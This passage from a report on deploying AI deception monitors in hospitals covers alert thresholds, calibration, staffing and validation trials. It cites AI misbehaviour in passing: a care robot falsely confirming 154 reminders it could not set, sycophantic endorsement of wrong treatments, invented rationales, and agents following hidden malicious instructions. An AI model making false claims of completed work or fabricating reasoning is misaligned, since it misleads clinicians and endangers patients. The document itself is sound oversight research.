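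The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to hospital care, or death. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but does not mention that the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with AI Consult.

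The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Some clinicians in the comparison group may also have used AI Consult weeks earlier and remembered what they had learned from it.

Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, even though it appeared in a mandatory pop-up. The reviewers considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. The trial offered no incentives to use the tool.

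### Whom the clinician should believe

Unlike AI Consult, which checks the clinician's work, a deception alert would check the AI system's. None of the Penda studies tested such an alert, so the argument for how to handle one relies on reasoning rather than their results.

A clinician who gets an AI Consult alert about a diagnosis has met the patient and can examine them again, as Njeri did with her stethoscope. If a monitor flags an AI summary, the results of two programs conflict, and the clinician cannot see how either was reached. About 93% of the monitor's alerts were false in the first section's example, so rejecting every flagged output would mean rejecting mostly honest ones, while ignoring the alerts would mean accepting every deceptive output.

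Clinicians may also struggle to tell good AI advice from bad by reading it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 visits in which clinicians used the first version of AI Consult. Harmful advice appeared in 115 of them, and 58% of it was reflected in the final notes, compared with 22% of the helpful advice. The gap may be exaggerated because, in most of the cases that reviewers called major, the model had failed to flag a problem, for instance by endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. The clinician could then appear to have adopted the advice without changing anything. Such an endorsement resembles sycophancy and gives the clinician little reason to look for the mistake.

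The clinician should therefore trust neither program until checking a source that neither can alter, such as the referral log. If the alert concerns the reasons for a diagnosis, the clinician can review the test results and reach a conclusion before rereading the AI system's explanation.

### Who should get the alert

A clinician can protect the patient but usually cannot repair the AI system. The care robot confirmed 154 reminders that it could not set. If each confirmation had sent nurses a separate alert, they would have corrected the errors one by one, and the fault would have remained. A team responsible for the system could have recognised that all the errors came from one missing function and stopped the robot from offering reminders.

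Such a team would also learn faster how far to trust the monitor. If the imaginary hospital divided its 216 daily alerts among 200 clinicians, each would see about one a day and a true one about every 12 days. Most would soon conclude that the alerts were useless. A central team would see all 16 true alerts every day and could work out which kinds of document cause the false ones. In their safety review, Agweyu and colleagues make the related suggestion that researchers test AI advice shown only to supervising physicians.

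But a team that reads its alerts in the morning cannot stop a nurse from giving ibuprofen the night before. It would be reasonable to send every alert to the team, and to involve the clinician when someone may rely on the output before the team can check it. If the team later confirms a deception, it would have to tell any clinician who has already used the output.

A deception alert should not pass through the AI system it concerns. Another Kenyan service, PROMPTS, uses AI to answer pregnant women's text messages and flags about 7% of them as potentially urgent. According to WVIA's *To prevent deaths in childbirth* (2026), those messages bypass the AI and go straight to a nurse. Similarly, a hospital whose AI system summarises clinicians' inboxes should keep deception alerts out of those summaries.

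The team also needs to be somewhat independent of the supplier, which has a commercial interest in finding that an alert was false. The supplier may be the only one able to fix the fault, but someone employed by the hospital should decide whether an output was deceptive and whether the system stays in use.

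## Choosing two thresholds for a hospital

A hospital should choose whether to log an output's deception score, review the output or hold it back based on how likely the output is to be deceptive and on the downsides of each response.

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, solved a similar problem for doctors who are unsure whether a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability of disease is below a lower threshold and treat without further tests if it is above a higher one. If the probability is between the two, the doctor should order a test and base the decision on the result. Logging an AI output corresponds to withholding treatment, reviewing it to testing, and holding it to treating.

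### What each response costs

Let p be the calibrated probability that an output is deceptive, and let L be the loss if someone acts on a deceptive output. A review adds a loss of r and prevents a share q of L. A hold adds a loss of h, including the harm from delay, and prevents all of L.

| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Log | pL |
| Review | r + p(1 − q)L |
| Hold | h |

Comparing the first two rows shows that a review is better than a log entry when p is above r/(qL). Comparing the last two shows that a hold is better than a review when p is above (h − r)/((1 − q)L).

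Suppose a review costs 1 unit, a hold costs 6, and acting on a deceptive output costs 100. If a review prevents 80% of the loss, the threshold is 1/80, or 1.25%, for a review and 5/20, or 25%, for a hold. These costs are illustrative, because no hospital appears to have measured them. The table shows the expected cost of each response at three probabilities, with the lowest in bold.

| Probability of deception | Log | Review | Hold |
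|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | **0.5** | 1.1 | 6 |
| 5% | 5 | **2** | 6 |
| 40% | 40 | 9 | **6** |

The assumption that a hold prevents all of the loss is doubtful for false reasoning, because a clinician who reads the reasoning again may still not notice that it is false. To prevent all of the loss, the hold would have to last until a clinician had done the work without the AI output, and h would have to include that time.

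### When three levels beat one

A medium level makes sense only if the review threshold is below the hold threshold, which simplifies to r < qh. The loss L cancels out, so the case for a medium level depends on how effective a review is and how much burden it imposes compared with a hold.

If a review prevented only 10% of the loss, qh would be 0.6, less than the review's cost of 1. Reviews would be better than log entries only above a score of 10%, but holds would already be better than reviews above 5.6%, so the hospital should use a binary flag that holds every output scoring above h/L, or 6%.

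A review can also be so effective that a hold is never worthwhile. The hold threshold is below 100% only if h − r is less than (1 − q)L. With the illustrative costs, three levels can therefore be useful only when a review prevents between 17% and 95% of the loss.

The next table applies these costs to the imaginary hospital's 10,000 daily outputs. The high band contains 10 deceptive and 20 honest outputs, the medium band 6 deceptive and 180 honest, and the low band 4 deceptive and 9,780 honest. Logging everything would cost 2,000 units a day.

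| Share of loss a review prevents | Cheapest binary flag | Its daily cost | Daily cost of three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Review high and medium | 696 | 796 |
| 80% | Review high and medium | 936 | 886 |
| 60% | Hold high | 1,180 | 1,006 |
| 10% | Hold high | 1,180 | 1,306 |

At 80%, the binary flag saves 1,064 units compared with logging everything, and adding a third level saves another 50. At 60%, the third level saves 174. With either the most or the least effective reviews in the table, three levels cost more than the binary flag.

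Reviews should catch false claims of completed actions more reliably than false reasoning, so a hospital could reasonably use a medium level for one kind of deception and a binary flag for the other.

Doctors' responses to a different kind of alert suggest that a human check may add little. Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,830 alerts about hospital patients at high risk of death in *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Doctors disagreed with 15.7% of the alerts. Their agreement predicted death within 30 days about as poorly as raising the alert threshold from 25% to 50% did, with AUROCs of roughly 0.55 to 0.57. Counting only the alerts doctors agreed with identified more of the patients who died than raising the threshold did, but also gave more false alarms. Nobody can look up whether a patient will die, so the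 result is more relevant to reviews of false reasoning than to checks against a referral log.

### Thresholds that depend on harm

Both thresholds fall as the potential loss rises. The table keeps the other costs the same and assumes that a review prevents 80% of the loss.

| Harm if someone acts on the output | Loss | Review above | Hold above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10 | 12.5% | Never |
| Moderate | 100 | 1.25% | 25% |
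| Severe | 1,000 | 0.125% | 2.5% |

When the harm is mild, even an output that is certain to be deceptive leads to a smaller total loss if it is reviewed (3 units, including the loss that the review fails to prevent) than if it is held (6 units). The hospital should therefore set a separate pair of thresholds for each harm rating.

These thresholds also determine the response to each of the four examples on the earlier grid of probability and harm. The warfarin summary, with a 3% chance of deception and severe potential harm, is held, as is the note about the cancer referral. The promised vitamin reminder, which is 90% likely to be deceptive, is only reviewed, and the letter about opening hours is logged. This ranking depends on the judgement that severe harm is 100 times as bad as mild harm.

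For severe harm, the review threshold of 0.125% is below the assumed prevalence of 0.2%. If outputs that could cause severe harm are deceptive as often as the rest, a hospital without a monitor should review all of them. A monitor would mainly help staff identify which ones they can safely leave unreviewed.

A mistaken harm rating can do more damage than a slightly inaccurate deception score, because an error of one grade changes the thresholds tenfold. Clinicians often disagree about harm, so a hospital could use the higher of two conflicting ratings to decide whether to review a case, but ask a senior clinician before using that rating to justify a hold.

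The harm done by a hold also varies. Delaying a warning about a drug allergy might do 60 units of harm instead of 6. With a potential loss of 1,000 units, this would raise the hold threshold from 2.5% to 29.5%.

The loss should also account for deceptive outputs that staff would notice without an alert. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, which evaluates alerts for palliative care, accounts for clinicians acting appropriately without an alert. If staff would notice 30% of deceptive outputs in their ordinary reading, a loss of 100 would become an expected loss of 70. The thresholds would rise to 1.8% and 36%, assuming a review still prevented 80% of the remaining loss.

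### Asking clinicians for the costs

Few clinicians could say what L is for a misleading discharge letter. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) suggests asking how many false positives someone would tolerate to find one true positive. If 16 unnecessary operations are acceptable to detect one ovarian cancer, the threshold for surgery is 1/(1 + 16), or about 6%.

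A hospital could ask its pharmacists how many honest medication summaries they would review to review one deceptive summary. An answer of 79 gives a review threshold of 1/80, or 1.25%. For the hold threshold, the hospital could ask how many honest summaries they would delay to hold back one deceptive summary that would otherwise only be reviewed. An answer of three gives 1/4, or 25%.

The pharmacists would need to know how often reviews miss a deception, because a review that is half as effective needs twice the probability of deception to be worthwhile. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) illustrates the same relationship with a drug that prevents heart attacks but causes an equally harmful side effect in 1% of patients. If the drug prevents 10% of heart attacks, it is worth giving to patients whose risk is above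 10%, but if it prevents 20%, the threshold falls to 5%.

Clinicians can also reveal their thresholds through their decisions. In *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015) showed 200 clinicians online cases with randomly varied probabilities of disease and asked them whether to rule the disease out, order tests or rule it in. For influenza, US doctors began testing at a probability of 4.5% and Swiss doctors at 32%. A hospital could do the same with AI outputs, asking clinicians whether to log, review or hold each one.

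The large difference between the two countries is also a reason not to copy another hospital's thresholds. The wording of the cases needs testing too, because two of the study's five conditions gave results that were hard to interpret. Patients should also take part, because they bear most of the loss and, as Wynants and colleagues note, their views tend to differ from doctors'.

### Turning a score into a probability

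These formulas work only if p is close to the real frequency of deception. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by 10 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but a patient with a 40% risk would be told 4%. At the imaginary hospital, the same error would change the high band's response from a hold to a review and the medium band's from a review to a log entry.

To calibrate a monitor, the hospital needs scored outputs that experts have labelled honest or deceptive. Platt scaling then fits a smooth curve to them:

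probability = σ(a × score + b)

This is the same σ as in the formula for linear probes. If the fit gave a = 8 and b = −8, a score of 0.5 would mean a probability of 1.8% and a score of 0.9 would mean 31%. The thresholds of 1.25% and 25% would correspond to scores of 0.45 and 0.86.

Isotonic regression is more flexible, because it fits a series of steps and requires only that the probability never fall as the score rises. But it may leave few places to put a threshold. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) tested 11 models on two tasks and found that isotonic regression reduced the number of distinct confidence levels from an average of 20.2 to 5.3, and sometimes to one. Platt scaling kept every level and was about equally well calibrated.

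Losing levels can help when the scores are in the wrong order. Going by the published rates in Zhang and colleagues' tests of AI agents, the highest scores were weaker evidence of a false claim than scores in the band below. Isotonic regression would merge those two bands and give them the same probability, whereas Platt scaling would keep the misleading order.

Neither method guarantees good calibration. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes that judge whether medical statements are correct, using several models and language styles. The average gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency was 34 percentage points for the raw scores, 23 after isotonic regression and 13.5 after Platt scaling. An error of 13.5 points would make a 1.25% review threshold meaningless. The error may be smaller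 at low probabilities, so a hospital should check calibration near its own thresholds instead of relying on an average.

The labelled outputs will usually contain far more deception than ordinary work does, so the probabilities need another correction. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) recalculates the share of alerts that are true at a new prevalence, much as the earlier arithmetic did for the imaginary hospital. The equivalent correction for a single probability multiplies its odds by the new odds of deception and divides by the old ones. If half of the labelled outputs were deceptive, a probability of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) falls to 1.8% (odds of 9 to 499) at a prevalence of 0.2%. An output would then need a probability of 86% on the original scale to get a review and 99.4% to get a hold.

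The correction assumes that only the prevalence has changed. It can't fix the errors that arise if the hospital introduces a new template and the monitor then gives honest letters higher scores. The hospital also needs a reasonable estimate of prevalence, because halving the estimate roughly halves every low probability.

### Comparing thresholds with a decision curve

Clinicians will rarely agree on one exact threshold. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, introduced a way to compare models and alerts over a range of thresholds. It uses the net benefit, which in terms of daily counts is

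true alerts − false alerts × t/(1 − t)

where t is the probability at which the response becomes worthwhile. At a threshold of 1.25%, the factor t/(1 − t) is 1/79, so 79 false alerts cancel out one true alert. A decision curve plots the net benefit against t.

The table gives points on three such curves for the imaginary hospital. Flagging nothing has a net benefit of zero at every threshold.

| Threshold probability | Flag high only | Flag high and medium | Flag every output |
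|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 15.8 | 10.0 |
| 1.25% | 9.7 | 13.5 | −106 |
| 6% | 8.7 | 3.2 | −617 |
| 25% | 3.3 | −51 | −3,307 |

Flagging the high and medium bands is best for any threshold between about 0.04% and 3.2%. If one pharmacist wanted a review threshold of 0.5% and another 3%, the hospital would not need to settle their disagreement, because it would flag the same bands at either threshold.

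A decision curve compares acting with not acting, so a hospital with three alert levels has to use it twice. At the 1.25% threshold, the hospital chooses between reviewing an output and only logging it, and flagging both the medium and high bands is best. At the 25% threshold, it chooses between holding an output and reviewing it, and only the high band is worth flagging.

### Matching alerts to staff

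Neither the cost formulas nor the decision curve takes account of whether anyone is free to respond. If a review takes 5 minutes and a hold takes 15 minutes of staff time, the imaginary hospital's alerts would create this workload each day:

| Level | Alerts | True alerts | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: hold | 30 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Medium: review | 186 | 6 | 15.5 |
| Low: log | 9,784 | 4 | 0 |

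The total is 23 hours a day, or about three eight-hour shifts. If the hospital had only 12 hours a day, the obvious plan would be to keep all the holds and spend the remaining time on reviews, which would cover 54 of the 186 medium outputs.

With the illustrative loss values, reviewing the high outputs would be better than holding them, because it leaves time to review 114 medium outputs. If half the loss from each hold is staff time and half is harm from delay, the remaining harm from deception and delay would be about 951 units a day with the holds and 906 without them. An hour of medium reviews prevents about 31 units of loss, while an hour spent upgrading high outputs from a review to a hold prevents about 22.

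This applies to outputs that could cause moderate harm. A hospital short of staff should still hold outputs that could cause severe harm, and it should order the review queue by probability multiplied by loss. If it held more outputs than staff could review, honest summaries would be unavailable for hours or days.

An hour of reviewing medium alerts costs 12 units and prevents about 31, so hiring more reviewers would be worthwhile if the estimates are right. If the hospital cannot hire them, it could automate some of the checks, as COMPOSER-LLM does for sepsis, or stop using the AI system for the documents that create the most work.

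*Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) provides formulas for the net benefit a hospital can achieve with limited resources. In one example, only three intensive care beds are free, which reduces the benefit of a model that recommends admissions. Converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovers some of the benefit, but false positives then do more harm. A hospital could similarly call in an on-duty pharmacist for the most dangerous AI outputs when its usual reviewers are busy. The hospital can use the formulas to discover a staffing problem before a model goes live.

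Another approach starts with the number of alerts that staff will accept. Martin-Loeches and Cai (2026), in *From Sentiment to Signal*, propose agreeing on an alert budget with the clinical team before training a model. Their example is a 20-bed intensive care unit that scores every patient six times a day, for a total of 120 scores a day. If staff will accept two alerts a day, at most 1.7% of scores can trigger one. If they also want at least one alert in three to be useful, the model must have a positive predictive value of at least 33%.

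Martin-Loeches and Cai stress that these numbers are only illustrative and that a budget should depend on staffing and the consequences of a missed case. An alert budget is a sensible limit but, used alone, a poor way to choose thresholds. A budget of 30 alerts a day would cover the imaginary hospital's high band but leave out all 186 medium outputs, even though they would be worth reviewing.

### False-positive rates, percentiles and round numbers

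Researchers who test deception monitors often choose the threshold that gives a fixed false-positive rate, such as 1%. This makes monitors easy to compare, but a fixed rate doesn't account for the harm a deception could do or the share of alerts that would be true.

The false-alarm rate may also change outside the test. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that use activations to predict whether an AI agent will carry out a malicious instruction hidden in its data. Two monitors had thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10%, but they produced false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of new cases. Gao calculates that a rate of at least 18.7% would have had about a 0.2% chance if the new cases had resembled the ones used to set the threshold. Another monitor had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of 38 unsafe cases when its threshold was set to limit false alarms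 to 5%.

Confirming a very low false-positive rate requires many honest examples. Gao shows that at least 59 independent examples are needed to be 95% confident that the rate is no more than 5%. By the same formula, a limit of 1% requires 299 examples, and a limit of 0.2%, the rate in the imaginary hospital's high band, requires about 1,500. With only these minimum numbers, the threshold would have to be the highest score among the honest examples, which could be too high to catch much deception.

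A hospital should also ask a supplier whether its false-positive rate is per token, per response or per patient. *Did you lie?* (2026) re-implemented the probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose published threshold was meant to flag 1% of ordinary responses. The released code appeared to use the top 1% of token scores instead, and *Did you lie?* could reproduce the published performance only by doing the same. Average scores over a response usually vary less than token scores, so the share of ordinary responses flagged may have been below 1%.

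Percentile thresholds flag a fixed share of outputs, such as the top 2%, which makes the workload predictable. But staff would get just as many alerts even if a software update cut the number of deceptive outputs from 20 a day to two. The same percentile can also work better at one hospital than at another. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* tested a model that predicts death within 30 days in intensive care. In one dataset, flagging the top 10% of patients identified 52% of deaths, and 55% of the alerts were correct. In another, it identified 34% of deaths, and 32% of the alerts were correct.

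A statistically optimal threshold still depends on assumptions about how much missed deceptions and false alerts matter, although it looks more objective. Many studies choose the threshold that maximizes the Youden index, which is the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, distinguish this kind of accuracy from practical usefulness. The imaginary hospital's flag for high and medium scores has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%, so its index is 0.78. Suppose a lower threshold raised these figures to 95% and 15%. The index would rise to 0.80, but to find three more deceptions a day, staff would have to review about 1,300 more alerts, which would take 108 hours at 5 minutes each.

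The threshold with the best Youden index can also be unstable. In the tests of medical probes, this threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 for one model, depending on the style of language.

Choosing the threshold with the fewest mistakes is even less suitable for a rare problem. At the imaginary hospital, flagging the high band produces 30 mistakes a day (20 false alerts and 10 missed deceptions), while never flagging anything produces only 20, all of them missed deceptions. The rule treats a false alert as equally bad as a missed deception, which Wynants and colleagues say is rarely appropriate. In their ovarian cancer example, the threshold with the fewest mistakes was 31%, and the model detected 88% of cancers. At a threshold of 6%, based on how bad each kind of mistake is, it detected 98%, but its false-positive rate rose from 15% to 39%.

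Round-number thresholds are easy to remember, but they can leave patients just below them without care they need. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) examines creatinine, which builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Two common severity scores use 3.5 mg/dL as a cut-off. In intensive care records, the risk of death peaked at that level and then fell as creatinine rose further, probably because the sickest patients get more aggressive treatment, such as continuous dialysis. That treatment might also help some patients with lower levels, but patterns in past records do not prove that treating patients earlier would save lives.

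A deception threshold could create the same pattern. Once staff review every output above a score of 0.5, outputs at 0.55 may cause less harm than outputs at 0.45. If the hospital later recalibrated the monitor on records of patient harm, the higher score could wrongly appear safer. The hospital should instead use experts' labels of the original outputs.

Rounding a calibrated probability matters little, since the costs are only estimates and a review threshold of 1% is about as defensible as 1.25%. Rounding a raw score is riskier because the probability it corresponds to can change. In the Platt scaling example, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 1.8%. If a new version of the AI system changed b from −8 to −11, the same score would correspond to 0.09%, and with a threshold of 0.5, staff would receive many outputs that were not worth reviewing.

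### Showing the number or the level

Dividing probabilities into levels discards information. Outputs with probabilities of 24% and 26% get different responses, but this matters little because the expected loss for the 24% output is 5.8 units if it is reviewed and 6 if it is held. Outputs with probabilities of 2% and 24% both get a medium alert. This matters more when there is a queue, because the 24% output should be reviewed first.

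Wynants and colleagues argue that a continuous risk estimate is more useful when there is time for discussion, or when a model separates cases poorly. They favour risk groups tied to recommended actions when staff must respond quickly. By that reasoning, a nurse about to give a drug needs an instruction, while a team investigating the AI system needs the probability and harm rating for each output.

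Neither group should get the raw score by itself, because its meaning varies between monitors. *Making AI Severity Scores More Reliable in Radiology* proposes showing radiologists two local error rates beside each AI score: the share of positive findings that are false and the share of negative ones that miss a disease. It also proposes an experiment in which radiologists would read the same images with and without these rates, but it gives no results.

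For deception alerts, the equivalent would be a line such as "about 1 in 3 outputs with this alert were deceptive". A medium alert would have to show "about 1 in 31", which some clinicians might take as a reason to ignore it. The alert could also state the potential harm to the patient, which is why a 3% chance is worth checking. Nobody appears to have compared these displays for deception alerts, so a hospital would have to guess which one its staff would act on.

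## Testing the alert levels before and after they go live

The thresholds in the previous section depend on how many deceptive and honest outputs fall in each score band, and those counts were invented. A hospital needs real counts before staff see any alerts. Reviewers produce them by labeling a sample of outputs without knowing the scores. The hospital has to repeat this work whenever the AI system or the monitor changes.

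### Labelling outputs as deceptive or honest

Chen, Lu and Simonetti, statisticians at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, describe how to test diagnostic AI models in *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (2023). They advise that the people who establish the correct answers should not see the algorithm's results, and that the developers should not see the test data. They also advise the developers to lock the algorithm before anyone collects or unmasks the test data.

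The same rules suit a deception monitor. A reviewer who knows that a discharge letter scored 0.9 will probably look harder for deception and find more of it, which would make the monitor look better than it is.

Reviewers need more than the AI system's output to label it. For a statement such as "referral sent", they need the referral log. For an explanation, they need the material the system received, the model version and a record of any other software the system used. The hospital has to store all this from the start, because it may be impossible to reconstruct later.

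Deception is harder to confirm than error. Reviewers can find a wrong dose by comparing the output with the prescription. To find deception, they have to compare the output with what the system did or relied on, some of which leaves no trace. For example, a system might copy an asthma diagnosis from a referral, then write a letter attributing it to test results. If the diagnosis is right and the test results exist, nothing in the patient's record contradicts the letter.

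Rerunning the model without the referral can settle only some of these cases, so reviewers need a third label, "cannot tell". The hospital should keep the undecided outputs in the results. If reviewers find 18 deceptive outputs among 600 with medium scores and cannot decide about another 18, the deceptive share is between 3% and 6%. Chen, Lu and Simonetti recommend a similar worst-case calculation for cases that an algorithm rejects for poor quality, because these may be the difficult ones. If a monitor cannot score some outputs, such as those in an unsupported language, the hospital should count any deceptive ones among them as missed.

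Two reviewers should label each output independently, and a third person should settle disagreements using a rule written in advance. Someone should also recheck every output labelled deceptive, still without seeing the score. If reviewers wrongly labelled 0.5% of honest outputs as deceptive, a random 10,000 outputs would include 20 correctly labelled deceptive and 50 wrongly labelled deceptive. The monitor would flag 16 of the 20 and about one of the 50, so its sensitivity would appear to be 24% instead of 80%.

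Wrong labels can also be concentrated at one end of a scale. In *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate how depressed people were from their conversations with Ash, an AI mental health app. The reference labels were the users' own scores on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. Another language model compared 750 conversations with the questionnaire answers and found direct contradictions in 10% of the conversations overall and in 33% of those from users with the lowest scores. A hospital should therefore recheck some labels from every level.

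### Silent running with samples from every level

In silent running, the monitor scores live outputs but staff see no alerts. Mass General Brigham tested Epic's second sepsis model this way. If the hospital already uses the AI system without a monitor, the test leaves patients no worse off. A reviewer who finds a dangerous deception should tell the care team at once. Telling them does not spoil the test as long as the reviewer records the label first.

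The hospital can check early whether the monitor gives the same output the same score twice. Chen, Lu and Simonetti point out that this check is cheap because it does not require correct answers. A monitor that reads activations should give nearly identical scores, but a language model that rates text may not. If one output in ten changes level when rescored, the hospital should fix the inconsistency before paying anyone to label outputs.

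Reviewers then label random samples from each level. The table assumes that the imaginary hospital runs its monitor silently for 30 days and that the monitor performs as in the first section.

| Level | Outputs in 30 days | Reviewed | Found deceptive | Outputs represented by each one reviewed | Estimated deceptive outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 900 | 300 | 100 | 3 | 300 |
| Medium | 5,580 | 620 | 20 | 9 | 180 |
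| Low | 293,520 | 3,000 | 1 | 98 | 98 |
| **Total** | **300,000** | **3,920** | **121** | | **578** |

If reviewers looked only at flagged outputs, they would never see a missed deception, and the monitor's sensitivity would appear to be 100%. Adding the low-level sample without correction barely helps, because 120 of the 121 deceptive outputs found were flagged, which gives an apparent sensitivity of 99%. The hospital reviewed one in three high-level outputs but one in 98 low-level ones, so it has to multiply each finding by the number of outputs it represents. The corrected sensitivity is 480 out of 578, or 83%, close to the true figure of 80%.

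That estimate depends heavily on the single deceptive output in the low-level sample. If reviewers had found none, the estimated sensitivity would have been 100%, and if they had found two, it would have been 71%. With one finding in 3,000, the 95% interval for missed deceptions in the month runs from about 2 to 545, which corresponds to a sensitivity from over 99% down to 47%.

### How many outputs to review

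The simplest design is a random sample of all outputs, regardless of alert level. At a prevalence of 0.2%, reviewers would have to read about 50,000 outputs to find 100 deceptive ones. If the monitor had flagged 80 of those 100, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would be about 71% to 87%. At 5 minutes each, the reviews would take nearly 4,200 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person. The 3,920 reviews in the table would take about 330 hours, or twice that if two reviewers read each output.

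Reviewers can find no deception in a large sample of low-level outputs even when the alerts miss many cases. If they find none in 3,000 outputs, the true rate could still be 0.1%, because at that rate about one in 20 samples of that size would contain none. That would mean about 10 missed deceptions a day, half of the 20 deceptive outputs that the imaginary hospital produces. To rule out more than one a day, reviewers would have to read nearly 30,000 low-level outputs without finding any.

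If software checks the AI's claims that it completed an action against the hospital's logs, reviewers can focus on false reasoning and sycophancy. Reviewers could also sample more heavily just below the first threshold, or among outputs that could cause severe harm. The results remain unbiased if the hospital records each sampling rate and weights the findings accordingly.

Repeated copies of one fault can make a sample seem more informative than it is. A monitor might flag all 154 cases of the care robot's false promise and still miss an invented rationale. The hospital should therefore report how many deceptive outputs there were and how many separate faults produced them.

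### What to report for each level

Chen, Lu and Simonetti describe using a few risk levels as a practical alternative to a continuous score, which takes a larger sample and more work to validate. They recommend reporting the observed risk and the likelihood ratio for each level. The table gives both for the silent run, with the likelihood ratios calculated from the weighted counts.

| Level | Observed frequency of deception | 95% interval | Band likelihood ratio |
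|---|---|---|---|
| High | 33% | 28% to 39% | about 260 |
| Medium | 3.2% | 2% to 5% | about 17 |
| Low | 0.03% | 0.001% to 0.19% | about 0.17 |

Here the share of true alerts rises with each level, and the intervals do not overlap. With a weaker monitor, reviewers would need to check more outputs to establish the order. If 15% of high alerts and 10% of medium ones were true, as estimated for the first Epic sepsis model, they would need nearly 700 outputs from each level to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Checking the order matters because the highest scores can be weaker evidence than those in the band below, as they seemed to be in the tests of AI agents.

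Tieleman and colleagues' study is a useful example because it includes the full counts for each band. Their model estimated the PHQ-9 score, which runs from 0 to 27 and has five standard severity bands. They tested it on 422 users whose data was not used in training. The AUROC was above 0.80 at every threshold they tried, and 88% of predictions were in the correct band or the one next to it.

The counts are less encouraging, because the model put only 43% of users in exactly the right band. It correctly classified 51 of the 127 users with severe depression (40%) and one of the 29 with minimal symptoms (3%), because it tended to predict scores near the middle. Placing every user in the "moderately severe" band would have come within one band for 80% of them, so the model's 88% is a modest improvement. With three alert levels, the "within one band" measure would be useless, because a monitor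 that rated every output medium would score 100%.

The counts also show what each predicted band means. The last column below does not appear in the study but follows from its counts.

| Predicted band | Users | Truly severe | Share truly severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Mild | 71 | 2 | 3% |
| Moderate | 126 | 18 | 14% |
| Moderately severe | 139 | 56 | 40% |
| Severe | 84 | 51 | 61% |

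The bands are in the right order, but more of the severely depressed users fell in the "moderately severe" band than in the "severe" band. A service that sent urgent help only to the "severe" band would miss 60% of these users. Tieleman and colleagues, who all work for the company that makes Ash, accept that the model needs better calibration at the upper end before anyone uses it to detect deterioration.

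A hospital should also report the harm that its monitor misses. An average could hide one dangerous output among many trivial ones, so the report should list every deceptive output that the monitor rated low but that could cause severe harm, and estimate how many similar outputs each one represents.

Results by ward, language and task are necessary, but they will be imprecise because each group is small. If the 121 deceptive outputs came equally from ten wards, each ward would have about 12. A monitor that flagged 10 of those 12 could have a true sensitivity from 52% to 98%. Testers would do well to choose a few comparisons in advance and collect extra outputs for them. Language should be one of these comparisons, because ChatGPT's fault in the reminder tests depended on it.

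### A trial of three levels against one

Running the alerts silently can show whether the levels separate deceptive outputs from honest ones, but not whether staff respond better to three levels than to a single flag. No trial appears to have tested this for deception alerts. The closest evidence comes from drug-interaction alerts, in studies that compare two hospitals, or one hospital before and after it changed its software.

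A group of hospitals could settle the question by randomly assigning wards to binary or graded alerts. All the wards would use the same monitor and the same lower threshold, so the same outputs would trigger an alert, and all would have the same amount of staff time for reviews. On wards with binary alerts, every alert would prompt staff to review the output. On wards with graded alerts, a medium alert would prompt a review and a high alert would hold the output.

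Some of the benefit of grading might come just from reviewing the most suspicious outputs first. A third group of wards could test this by using a single flag with a review queue sorted by score. If these wards did as well as those with three levels, the hospitals would not need the labels.

The main outcome should be the number of harmful deceptive outputs that staff act on. Reviewers who don't know which alerts a ward used would count them, sampling from every level as in silent running. Suppose staff act on 30% of harmful deceptive outputs with a binary flag and 20% with three levels. The trial would need about 290 harmful deceptive outputs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more to allow for similarities within a ward.

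If a quarter of the imaginary hospital's deceptive outputs could cause moderate or severe harm, each half of the hospital would produce about 2.5 such outputs a day. Collecting 290 from each half would take almost four months even if the reviewers found every one. Because they could read only a sample, one hospital would need far longer, so the trial would have to include several hospitals.

Response time should run from when the output appears until someone finishes checking it, because staff can acknowledge an alert without acting on it. The monitor would record the score band on every ward, including those where staff saw only a flag. Researchers could then compare response times for outputs in the same band between wards with three levels and wards with only a flag. Three levels would probably shorten response times for high scores, but they might leave medium ones unchecked for too long.

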